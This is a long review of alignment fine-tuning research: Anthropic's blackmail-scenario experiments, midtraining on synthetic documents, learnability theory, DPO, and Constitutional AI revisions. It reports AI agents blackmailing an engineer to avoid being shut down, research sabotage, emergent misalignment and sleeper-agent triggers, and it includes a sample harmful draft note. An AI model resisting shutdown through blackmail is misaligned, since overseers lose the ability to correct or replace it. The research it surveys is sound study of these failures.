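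Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms, since "knowledge" and "format" can mean many things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

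A program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be very long without a model, but with one it only has to contain what adapts the model, such as a prompt, some compressed training examples or a few new weights. The hypothesis is that many tasks with high complexity have low complexity once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute C exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. The best performance from a purely pretrained model could take gigabytes, however, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude.

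This supports the hypothesis in a limited form, but the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions. A model that gives dangerous advice is usually able to give safe advice but doesn't. Pretraining supplies bad habits as well as good ones, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that these habits are hard to remove. It describes an effect called alignment elasticity, in which models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. Good outputs are enough only if they also change how a model behaves in situations the examples don't cover.

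### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied such a situation at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests, AI models acting as agents in fictional companies, including Claude 4 models, had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model learns from the company's email that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair.

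Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the training data. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. They think that when the model was placed in an agent's role, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

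Their first remedy was to train on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. A language model then kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these cut Sonnet 4's rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well.

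They then generated new good responses with an added instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which they removed before training. The best version of the instruction described an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, strongly opposed to deception and willing to argue against unjust rules without breaking them. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript they kept, but it now tended to discuss its values and obligations. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3%. Dataset size does not explain the gap, since a partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results.

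In the most efficient dataset, which departed from the test scenarios, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what went wrong in an earlier blackout and suggests faster ways to get approval. Training on three million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios.

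| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| No additional training | 22% |
| Tempting scenarios, misdeed declined (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Tempting scenarios, declined with ethical reasons (29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Tempting scenarios, declined with ethical reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
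| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The last row concerns how Claude wrote the advice. It drafted and improved a dilemma, then answered it under a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Finally, it reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Skipping the dilemma revision raised misalignment to 2%, within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%. The unrevised answers were presumably decent advice, yet training on them barely reduced misalignment.

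The model trained on the advice data also seems to have learned something broader than how to pass the test. It had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the tempting scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

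These experiments are the best evidence that improving good examples can achieve what might seem to require bad ones. Better-argued refusals removed most of the misbehaviour left in the 15% result, which a developer could easily have taken as a sign that the model needed to see misdeeds and learn to avoid them. Research on preference training supports the same conclusion, since Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most in DPO.

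But good outputs of this kind may still compare good conduct with bad, even though SFT had no bad outputs to train against. After training on the advice data, the model listed five options in the blackmail scenario, starting with blackmail, and explained at length why blackmail was wrong. Kutasov and colleagues describe their best methods as teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others. Another variant put the contrast in the prompt by placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before highly aligned responses during training, which reduced misalignment further.

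### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations a model brings from pretraining. They trained base models on synthetic documents before any chat training, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Some documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave admirably, with narration explaining their decisions. Few had anything to do with blackmail, and many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations.

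The control model, which received only a general set of chat transcripts, blackmailed 65% of the time. Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories reduced this to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the table because these models began from a base model and the figure covers blackmail alone.) Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers emphasised psychological health in these stories but suspect any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

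Models recalled the constitution less accurately when Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the documents as chat questions and answers containing the same information. The researchers suggest that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas chat examples that assert unfamiliar facts may teach the assistant to make things up.

The instructions for writing the documents allow a document to criticise the constitution, but any words it attributes to Claude or another real AI model must follow the constitution, because a model could otherwise "learn that this is how they behave". This rule was a precaution, and the team did not test what would happen without it.

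OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar comparison, with less encouraging results. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices in fictional scenarios, and another on the same number about AIs that make bad ones. A third model was not trained on either set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good conduct did best and the one trained on bad conduct did worst. On most of the chat tests, however, those two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

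The blackmail test was an exception. The good documents helped more there, which agrees with Anthropic's result. But on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the documents about bad conduct gave the better model. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour may make such failures more salient to a model, so it learns faster from reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, and Anthropic's described a particular character in far more detail. Still, OpenAI's experiment makes it hard to assume that good documents help because they are good, or that bad ones must do harm.

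### Why demonstrations fall short

A set of good answers rarely shows why they are good. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama 3.1 8B base models on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses. One model's documents gave the reason as a belief that things should be affordable, and the other's gave it as a fondness for American culture. Both models then went through SFT on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured American positions in politics. Because the chats were the same for both models, they could not have determined on their own which value each model learned.

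They applied the same method to agents that discover their company may replace them. Training on documents about a set of principles, followed by SFT on good conversations, reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. SFT alone, on responses that included the model's reasoning, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. The advantage of the documents shrank as the SFT data grew, and with the largest datasets both approaches reduced misbehaviour to nearly zero on Qwen3-32B. Enough well-reasoned examples may therefore make up for missing documents, at least on this test.

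De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons on a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with boxed answers, and it then boxed 10.3% of its answers on other subjects. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%. But a neutral sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, also raised the figure from 10.3% to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit that Anthropic attributes to ethical reasoning could likewise come from another feature of the text.

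They also found that the gains can fade. They continued SFT on Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models with harmless, unrelated examples that the original Qwen3-32B had answered. At the worst point, the model trained only on good conversations had lost 88% of its improvement on the misbehaviour test, and the one also trained on documents had lost 39%. These figures come from single training runs. They suggest that good examples can establish a behaviour without making it last, but no model in the comparison was trained on bad outputs, and gains from that training might have faded just as fast.

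Making sure that a dataset contains only good outputs is also harder than it sounds. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing responses with undesirable traits from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for synthetic records of agents at work. Deleting harmful actions from the records did not remove the extra misalignment in models trained on them, but generating harmless records from the start reduced it. A response can apparently carry the tendencies of the model that wrote it even when nothing in it looks wrong. This may partly explain why Anthropic's filtered transcripts had so little effect and its rewritten ones had so much.

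### The comparison that is missing

The SFT experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* compare good examples with better ones. None of them added rejected responses, so they can't show whether bad outputs would have helped. A method that trained on the same advice and also made bad advice less likely might have reached 1% with less data, behaved better in unfamiliar situations, or done no better.

Anthropic's production models also went through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's bad samples as well as its good ones, so they did not learn from good outputs alone. Kutasov and colleagues ran this stage on four versions of a smaller Claude model to test whether the benefit of the documents would last. The versions trained on documents kept their advantage, but alignment improved during reinforcement learning in all four, so there was still room for improvement after training on good examples.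 In a separate experiment, the team added unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to some of the harmlessness exercises, and misbehaviour on the blackmail-style tests fell faster.

Reinforcement learning may matter less elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* finds that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, though it does not extend the claim to other models. Those properties include unwanted ones, such as a tendency to blackmail in the same contrived scenarios.

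Kutasov and colleagues write that training on demonstrations of desired behaviour is "often insufficient", and that their methods cannot replace good reinforcement learning. They added explanation and variety to the demonstrations, but it remains open whether adding examples of bad behaviour would have worked as well. They had the material for a direct test, since every rewritten answer in the advice data began as a weaker draft. Comparing a model trained on the rewrites alone with one trained on the same rewrites plus the drafts as rejected responses would show how much the drafts contribute.

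## The view that models learn from the contrast between good and bad outputs

On the contrast view, Anthropic discarded useful data when it trained on the rewritten advice and left out the weaker drafts, because good outputs show a model what to do but not the limits of what is acceptable.

### The argument from the edge

The argument treats the acceptable answers to a prompt as a region in the space of all possible answers.

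1. A good output shows the model one point inside the region, but not where the region ends.
2. Any finite set of good outputs fits many different regions, some of them much too wide.
3. A model has to answer prompts that its training data do not contain, so it must in effect settle on one of these regions.
4. A bad output rules out every region that contains it, and a bad output just beyond the edge rules out regions that are only slightly too wide.

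If all of this is right, training needs bad outputs, and near misses are the most useful kind.

Suppose the training data on bathroom mould contain many good answers, some recommending bleach and others vinegar. A model could learn that any combination of these products is acceptable, since nothing in the data contradicts that. More answers recommending bleach alone or vinegar alone would not correct this, but one rejected answer that recommends mixing the two would. Hamdan and Yuret's experiment with science questions is consistent with this view, because the wrong answers that helped most were nearly right.

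The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model learns only from its fine-tuning data. Pretraining data probably includes many warnings against mixing bleach and vinegar, so a base model would already have some basis for choosing among the possible regions. Whether the argument holds for a real model depends on how much pretraining has taught it about the boundary between good and bad outputs.

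### What a learner can infer from correct examples

Learning theory has a precise version of this argument. In 1967, Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from correct sentences alone. According to *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), Gold was responding to a claim from psycholinguistics, now contested, that infants learn grammar this way.

Gold models language learning as a game. A language is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. An adversary reveals the strings of the true language one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After every string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is always right. The learner gets no feedback on its guesses and never sees a string from outside the language.

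Gold proved that no learner can always succeed at this, even with fairly simple families of languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses integers in place of sentences. In a simplified version, the candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer a, "all integers from a upwards". The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". If the learner never makes that guess, the adversary keeps counting up forever, and the learner fails on that language. If the learner does make it, the adversary reveals −1 and continues counting up until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner makes the expected guess every time, the adversary ends up listing every integer, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

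A learner that always guesses "all integers" does no better. If the true language is "from 0 upwards", every number it sees fits its guess, so nothing corrects it. Its guess is the formal counterpart of a region that is too wide.

Labelled errors solve the problem because a learner that also sees −1 with the label "not in the language" can rule out every candidate that reaches below 0. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates Gold's general result that a learner can identify the true language from any countable list (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends) when the stream labels every possible string as inside or outside the language. The learner only has to name the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate disagrees with the true language about some string, and the learner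 drops that candidate when the string appears.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this to false statements by chatbots. In their model, the true language is the set of all correct statements. A detector sees correct statements one by one, can check whether the chatbot would produce any given statement, and must eventually decide whether all of the chatbot's output is correct. They prove that a detector can succeed for a collection of languages exactly when a learner could identify the languages in it, which is rarely possible from correct examples alone. If the detector also sees errors labelled as errors, it can succeed for every countable collection. They see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback.

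There are exceptions, including one of Karbasi and colleagues' own examples, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. They say that detection is impossible for this collection, but that seems to be a slip. A learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, and it will be right as soon as the adversary reveals the smallest number in the language. More generally, Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identification from correct examples works when every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate fully contains. Good examples can therefore reveal the edge if the learner's candidates are suitably limited.

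### Writing good answers without finding the edge

A chatbot, however, only has to produce a good answer, not describe the set of all good answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed Gold's game accordingly, so that the learner outputs a string after each turn instead of naming a language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs is new and belongs to the true language. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, using only correct examples.

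The integer game shows why this task is easier. Any number larger than those the learner has seen belongs to the true language, whichever candidate that is, so the learner can output one without ever finding the lower edge. Similarly, a model that recommends a commercial mould remover, ventilation and a rinse can stay well inside the acceptable region without knowing exactly which mixtures are dangerous.

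This is a strong reply to the argument from the edge, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method may end up producing strings from a smaller and smaller part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied a large class of generators, including ones that predict the next token. They proved that, for most collections of languages, these generators cannot both avoid errors and cover the whole language when the examples are all correct. Doing both becomes possible for every countable collection when the learner also sees strings from outside the language. Negative examples may therefore matter less for avoiding bad answers than for keeping a model from becoming narrow and overcautious as it avoids them.

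Even the positive result may have little practical use. It guarantees only that the learner eventually succeeds, and Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Generation* that for some simple classes of languages, the number of examples required can exceed any computable bound.

### What this means for fine-tuning

None of these theorems proves that fine-tuning needs bad outputs. They describe what a learner can achieve when it knows only its list of candidates and an adversary chooses the worst order of examples. Developers instead choose examples that help the model learn, and a pretrained model has strong priors about which answers are acceptable. In An, Kim and Kim's experiment, for instance, models trained on refusals without the requests still learned to decline unsafe requests. The theorems also treat an answer as either in a language or out of it, whereas a developer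 may be satisfied if bad answers are rare enough.

The results about labelled errors do not transfer easily either, because they assume that the learner eventually sees a label for every possible string, and real datasets include labels for only a tiny fraction. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a setting closer to safety training, in which the learner sees examples from a target language and a harmful language, each labelled with the language it came from. The two languages can overlap, and the learner must produce strings that are in the target language but not in the harmful one.

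They proved that no learner can always identify the safe part, even though it eventually sees every harmful string. Strings that belong to neither language never appear, so the learner still lacks many of the negative examples it would need. Producing safe strings is also at least as hard as identifying a language, because their learner must recognise when no safe string exists, and an algorithm that could do that could also work out which candidate languages contain which others.

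The problem becomes solvable in a variant where every possible combination of target and harmful language leaves infinitely many safe strings. A chatbot's situation may be closer to this variant, since it can usually find a new way to word a refusal. But in the general case, a collection of harmful answers doesn't restore the guarantee that complete labels would give, which is a reason to be wary of the simplest form of the contrast view.

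Li, Jiang and colleagues study a formal model related to preference pairs, in which the learner sees pairs of one good string and one bad string without being told which is which. The learner can learn much less from such pairs than from a single string known to be good. For example, if the two candidate languages have no strings in common and every pair contains one string from each, the learner can never tell which language is correct, however many pairs it sees, whereas one correct example would be enough.

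Learning from pairs can be more robust to errors in the data, however. Suppose each candidate contains every string except one forbidden string. If a list of supposedly good strings may contain a single error, the adversary can include the forbidden string, and no learner can identify it. In a list of pairs, the forbidden string appears in every correct pair, so a learner can find it by its recurrence. Actual preference pairs are also labelled with the better response, which removes the ambiguity. They might keep some of the robustness, but the paper does not analyse directed pairs.

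The theory is more directly relevant to reward models and other judges than to the language models they help train. A judge has to recognise bad answers it has not seen before, which is the detection problem Karbasi and colleagues analyse, while the language model only has to write good ones. A developer could agree with all of Gold's argument, use bad outputs to train a judge, and still fine-tune the language model only on answers the judge accepts.

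### How DPO uses a rejected response

DPO is the simplest widely used way to train a language model directly on the contrast between good and bad outputs. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) motivate preference training by arguing that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it half of the time, as it would if it imitated them.

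They start from the usual reinforcement learning goal, a high reward r with a KL penalty weighted by β. The best distribution for this goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then divides by a number Z(x) that makes the total 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it is very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model of preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels. Let a(y) stand for log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], the log-ratio of a response. It is positive if the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if it has become less probable. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the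 rejected one, the margin and the loss are

m = β × ( a(y_w) − a(y_l) )

DPO loss = −E[ log σ(m) ]

This is the loss for a reward model, with the language model's own log-ratios in place of the scores. To see how training responds to a pair, take the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

∇ DPO loss = −β × E[ σ(−m) × ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ) ]

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which pushes toward a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. SFT on the chosen responses would have only the first of the two terms in the last bracket. The factor σ(−m) weights the update, and it is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows.

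The table works through four cases with β = 0.1, which is Rafailov and colleagues' default.

| Situation | a(y_w) | a(y_l) | Margin | Loss | Update weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Chosen down, rejected up | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Both down, rejected further | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

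The model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0 at first. In the second row, the chosen response has become about 7.4 times as probable as before (e² ≈ 7.4), and the rejected response has fallen to about a twentieth of its old probability. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Despite these changes, the update weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.378, so training still pushes on this pair at about three quarters of its original strength. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the log-ratios would have to be 22 apart. Small changes to each token can add up to a gap that large, because a response can have hundreds of tokens.

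The last row has the same loss as the second, even though the chosen response has become less probable. The loss depends only on the gap, so it allows likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses become less probable as probability mass moves to other outputs.

Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO without the update weight can cause the model to degenerate. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO with the weight did at least as well as a standard reinforcement learning method at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But both methods make bad outputs less likely, so this result can't show whether doing so is necessary.

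### When pushing down helps

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO and related methods with methods that only imitate good responses. It separately tests whether training on fresh samples from the model helps. The largest model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the study remains useful because it looks for the conditions under which learning from bad responses and using fresh samples each matter.

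A toy calculation shows how a negative gradient can speed up training. Suppose a model can give only three answers: a good one with probability 10%, a bad one with 60% and a third with 30%. Suppose also that training directly adjusts the score behind each probability.

| | Good answer | Bad answer | Third answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| One step that raises the good answer | 31% | 41% | 28% |
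| One step that also lowers the bad answer | 34% | 28% | 38% |

In this example, imitation alone lowers the probability of the bad answer. Adding the negative gradient lowers it much further and slightly raises the probability of the good answer. Most of the additional probability taken from the bad answer goes to the third answer, which is fine if that answer is harmless. In a real model the answers share weights, so imitation can be less effective than it is here. Tajwar and colleagues found that training only on preferred responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones, and the gap between them hardly grew.

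Their main experiments used tasks where they could control how far the best responses were from what the model already tended to write. In one task, the reward was highest for the shortest responses, which the starting model rarely produced, and DPO did much better than imitating the preferred responses. In another, the reward was highest for responses close to the average length in the data, about 203 tokens, and all the methods did about equally well. On more realistic preference data, DPO again gained more than imitation, with both a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Mistral 7B. They measured these gains with a reward model rather than human judges.

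In a simpler test, where each response was a string of ten symbols, adding a term to an imitation method to lower the probability of the worse responses closed most of its gap to a DPO-like method. This is the cleanest evidence in the study for the contrast view, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

Fresh samples helped under similar conditions. When the best responses were improbable at the start, reinforcement learning improved faster with small batches from the latest version of the model than with large batches that had become outdated. When the best responses were already common, freshness made little difference. On-policy sampling lets a model improve in stages, as rare good responses become common and the next round of sampling produces better ones. Combining on-policy sampling with learning from contrast also worked well. A version of DPO that drew new pairs from the model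 as it trained beat both ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks where the best responses were initially improbable.

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing mode-covering from mode-seeking methods. Imitation is mode-covering, which means it trains the model to put some probability on every good response in the data. A mode-seeking method can quickly concentrate probability on a few good responses. They prove that for suitable data a negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as fast as imitation does. The negative gradient also helps raise the chosen response's probability if the updates that raise the two responses do not, on average, point in the same direction. This condition may fail when the two responses are very similar.

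This speed may come with less variety. Kalavasis and colleagues hoped that negative examples would let a model avoid errors without narrowing its range of outputs, but a mode-seeking method tends to concentrate probability on a few responses. The theorem describes the best that any learner could do with labelled errors, and DPO may not use them as the best learner would.

The results help to reconcile the contrast view with the view that good outputs are enough. LIMA and URIAL worked on behaviour that a base model could already produce easily, such as a polite and organised answer to an ordinary question, so imitation should be enough. A negative gradient should matter more when the model strongly favours a bad response, for example when an adversarial prompt makes a harmful answer the most probable. Tajwar and colleagues did not test safety, so this is an extrapolation from their experiments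 on length and general quality.

### Does contrast sharpen the distinction?

If models learn the boundary between good and bad responses from contrast, one might expect training on pairs to make the difference clearer inside the model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, looked for such a change in three instruction-tuned models of 3 or 4 billion parameters. They trained each model with six preference methods, then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations which of two responses is preferred.

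DPO made the preferred and rejected responses harder to separate in two of the three models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. They became easier to separate with KTO, which trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. DPO barely changed the models' answer quality. Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 6.33 to 6.45, and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39.

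A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the DPO models may still represent the distinction. All six methods used bad outputs, so the study does not compare contrast with imitation. It is still evidence against the idea that training on pairs always teaches a model a clearer concept of good and bad. DPO may sometimes change only which responses the model produces.

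### Bad outputs that the model catches itself

*Emergent Alignment*, a 2026 preprint by Martin Kolář, makes a stronger claim than Tajwar and colleagues do: that negative examples were critical. It builds on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task begins to give unethical answers to unrelated questions. Kolář tried to prevent this while still training the model on such a task, one involving code hacking.

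At intervals during training, the model answers ordinary questions, and a frozen copy of the original model judges whether each answer is ethical. When the copy flags an answer, it becomes the rejected response in a preference pair, and a newly generated ethical answer becomes the chosen one. Training then minimises

loss = SFT loss on the coding task + 0.1 × DPO loss on the pairs

The preprint omits the minus sign from the DPO term, presumably by mistake, since training on the term as printed would favour the bad answers. The instructions for the replacement require it to answer the question and not be a refusal. The DPO term had almost no effect on how well the model learned the coding task, and the whole procedure lengthened training by about 3%.

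A larger model then graded answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. The table gives the average scores over five runs with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Alignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Emergent Alignment | 91 ± 0.7 |
| Representation engineering (steering internal activations) | 90 ± 0.8 |
| Inoculation prompting (asking for the bad behaviour during training) | 88 ± 0.2 |
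| Constitutional AI | 87 ± 2.0 |
| Honest confessions (training the model to admit misbehaviour) | 86 ± 1.5 |
| No alignment step | 85 ± 2.1 |

The six-point gain over no alignment step is probably real but hard to interpret. Kolář notes that the grader gives 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagrees with, so even the untreated model's average is in a range where many answers may be harmless. The one-point lead over representation engineering is too small to mean much, given the variation between runs.

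The evidence that bad outputs were necessary is weaker still. Kolář gives no scores for the failed attempts with the SFT loss alone and does not describe their training data. Those attempts may have failed because they used too few good answers, or because the answers were too much like Anthropic's first refusals, which gave no reasons. A fair test would use the SFT loss to train on the same ethical answers, without the flagged ones, and report the score alongside the existing results. Without that test, we can't tell whether the six-point difference came from the chosen answers, the rejected ones or both.

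The method restored misaligned models from every stage of the harmful training that Kolář tried, and the wording of the ethical question made little difference. The main version of the question was whether an answer obeyed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Other versions were what Jesus would do and what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do.

It had less success with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. In that test, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the self-check found nothing wrong until the trigger was present, and training could correct the behaviour only then. A model's own bad outputs can teach it only about mistakes it makes during training, so the choice of prompts limits what this kind of contrast can correct.

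## The view that bad outputs are best used as drafts to criticise and revise

When the self-check in *Emergent Alignment* detected an unethical answer, Kolář trained the model to be less likely to give that answer. A developer could instead ask a model what is wrong with the answer and train only on a corrected version.

The case for revising bad outputs rests on the idea that noticing a mistake is easier than avoiding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study, compares this to the many computing problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. If a model's second attempt is better than its first, training on second attempts should teach it to produce the better answer the first time. The corrections also address mistakes the model actually makes, and training never raises the probability of the bad text.

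### Constitutional AI, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a note to a flatmate who keeps eating the user's yoghurt. Constitutional AI would turn this request into training data.

1. A helpful-only model writes the draft, because a safety-trained model would rarely write a harmful one. The note reads: "Hands off my yoghurt, you greedy pig. I've put laxatives in the next one."
2. A program picks a principle at random from a written list and asks the model to criticise the note by it. Suppose the principle concerns dangerous or illegal content. The model writes that drugging someone's food could injure them and is a crime.
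3. The program asks for a rewrite without the problem. The model writes: "Hands off my yoghurt, you greedy pig."
4. The program picks another principle, this time about offensive language. The model criticises the insult and tries again: "Hi Sam, my yoghurts keep disappearing. Could you ask before you take one? I'm happy to buy extra if we split the cost."
5. The developer uses SFT to train a base model to answer the original request with the revised note.

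The loss in the last step is −log π(revised note | request), which includes neither the draft nor the critiques. The draft still shapes the data, because each revision starts from its text and corrects one of its faults. The base model is never trained on the laxative threat, but it may be trained on the insult, since Bai and colleagues used the revisions from every round, which would include a half-corrected note.

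"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used 16 principles and about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and collected four revisions for each prompt. To keep the final model useful, the training data also included the helpful-only model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary requests. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples in the prompt.

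The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made a less visible difference. Harmlessness scores from a preference model trained on human judgments rose with each round of revision, though Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less reliable at higher values. Helpfulness scores fell with each round, which is partly unavoidable because refusing to help someone hack a neighbour's wifi is less helpful to that person.

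Crowd workers then compared the trained models in conversation. The model trained on revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either.

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had the model trained on revisions write two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. They trained a preference model on these choices and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting model was significantly more harmless than all the earlier models. Constitutional AI therefore uses bad outputs twice, first as drafts and then as the rejected responses in comparisons. Bai and colleagues describe the first stage mainly as preparation for the second.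 Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model sometimes writes, and training on revisions makes the good ones common enough to find.

### Is the critique necessary?

A developer could skip the critique and ask for a less harmful version. Bai and colleagues tried this and found that critiques made revisions more harmless in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally more harmless than the drafts. They still kept the critiques because these offer some view of the model's reasoning and might help uncover subtler harms.

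Saunders and colleagues found something similar a few months earlier with summaries. In one of their examples, a model's summary sets a story about a king in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary mentions Minecraft. Large models improved their summaries both with and without a critique, while small models hardly improved them either way. Critiques gave an advantage only when the model wrote several and a scoring step picked the most helpful one. Even then, writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

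They also found that models could recognise poor summaries more reliably than explain what was wrong with them, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A written critique may therefore leave out information the model could have used. However, these models all date from 2022, and current ones are much better critics.

### Keeping the draft as the rejected response

After revision, the developer has two versions of one response and expects the revision to be better. The developer can train on the two as a revision pair, with the revision as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one.

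D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that pairing a bad response with its revision teaches a model more than pairing two independently written responses. Independent responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality. If the threatening yoghurt note is short and the friendly one is long and signed, a model might learn to write long, signed notes. If an editor removes only the threat, there is little else to learn from the pair.

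In Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the model in training writes a draft and a stronger model edits it lightly. In the experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the drafts and GPT-4 Turbo edited them. In one example, Llama's answer miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table as two out of five, and the revision keeps the outline of the answer but corrects the count to three.

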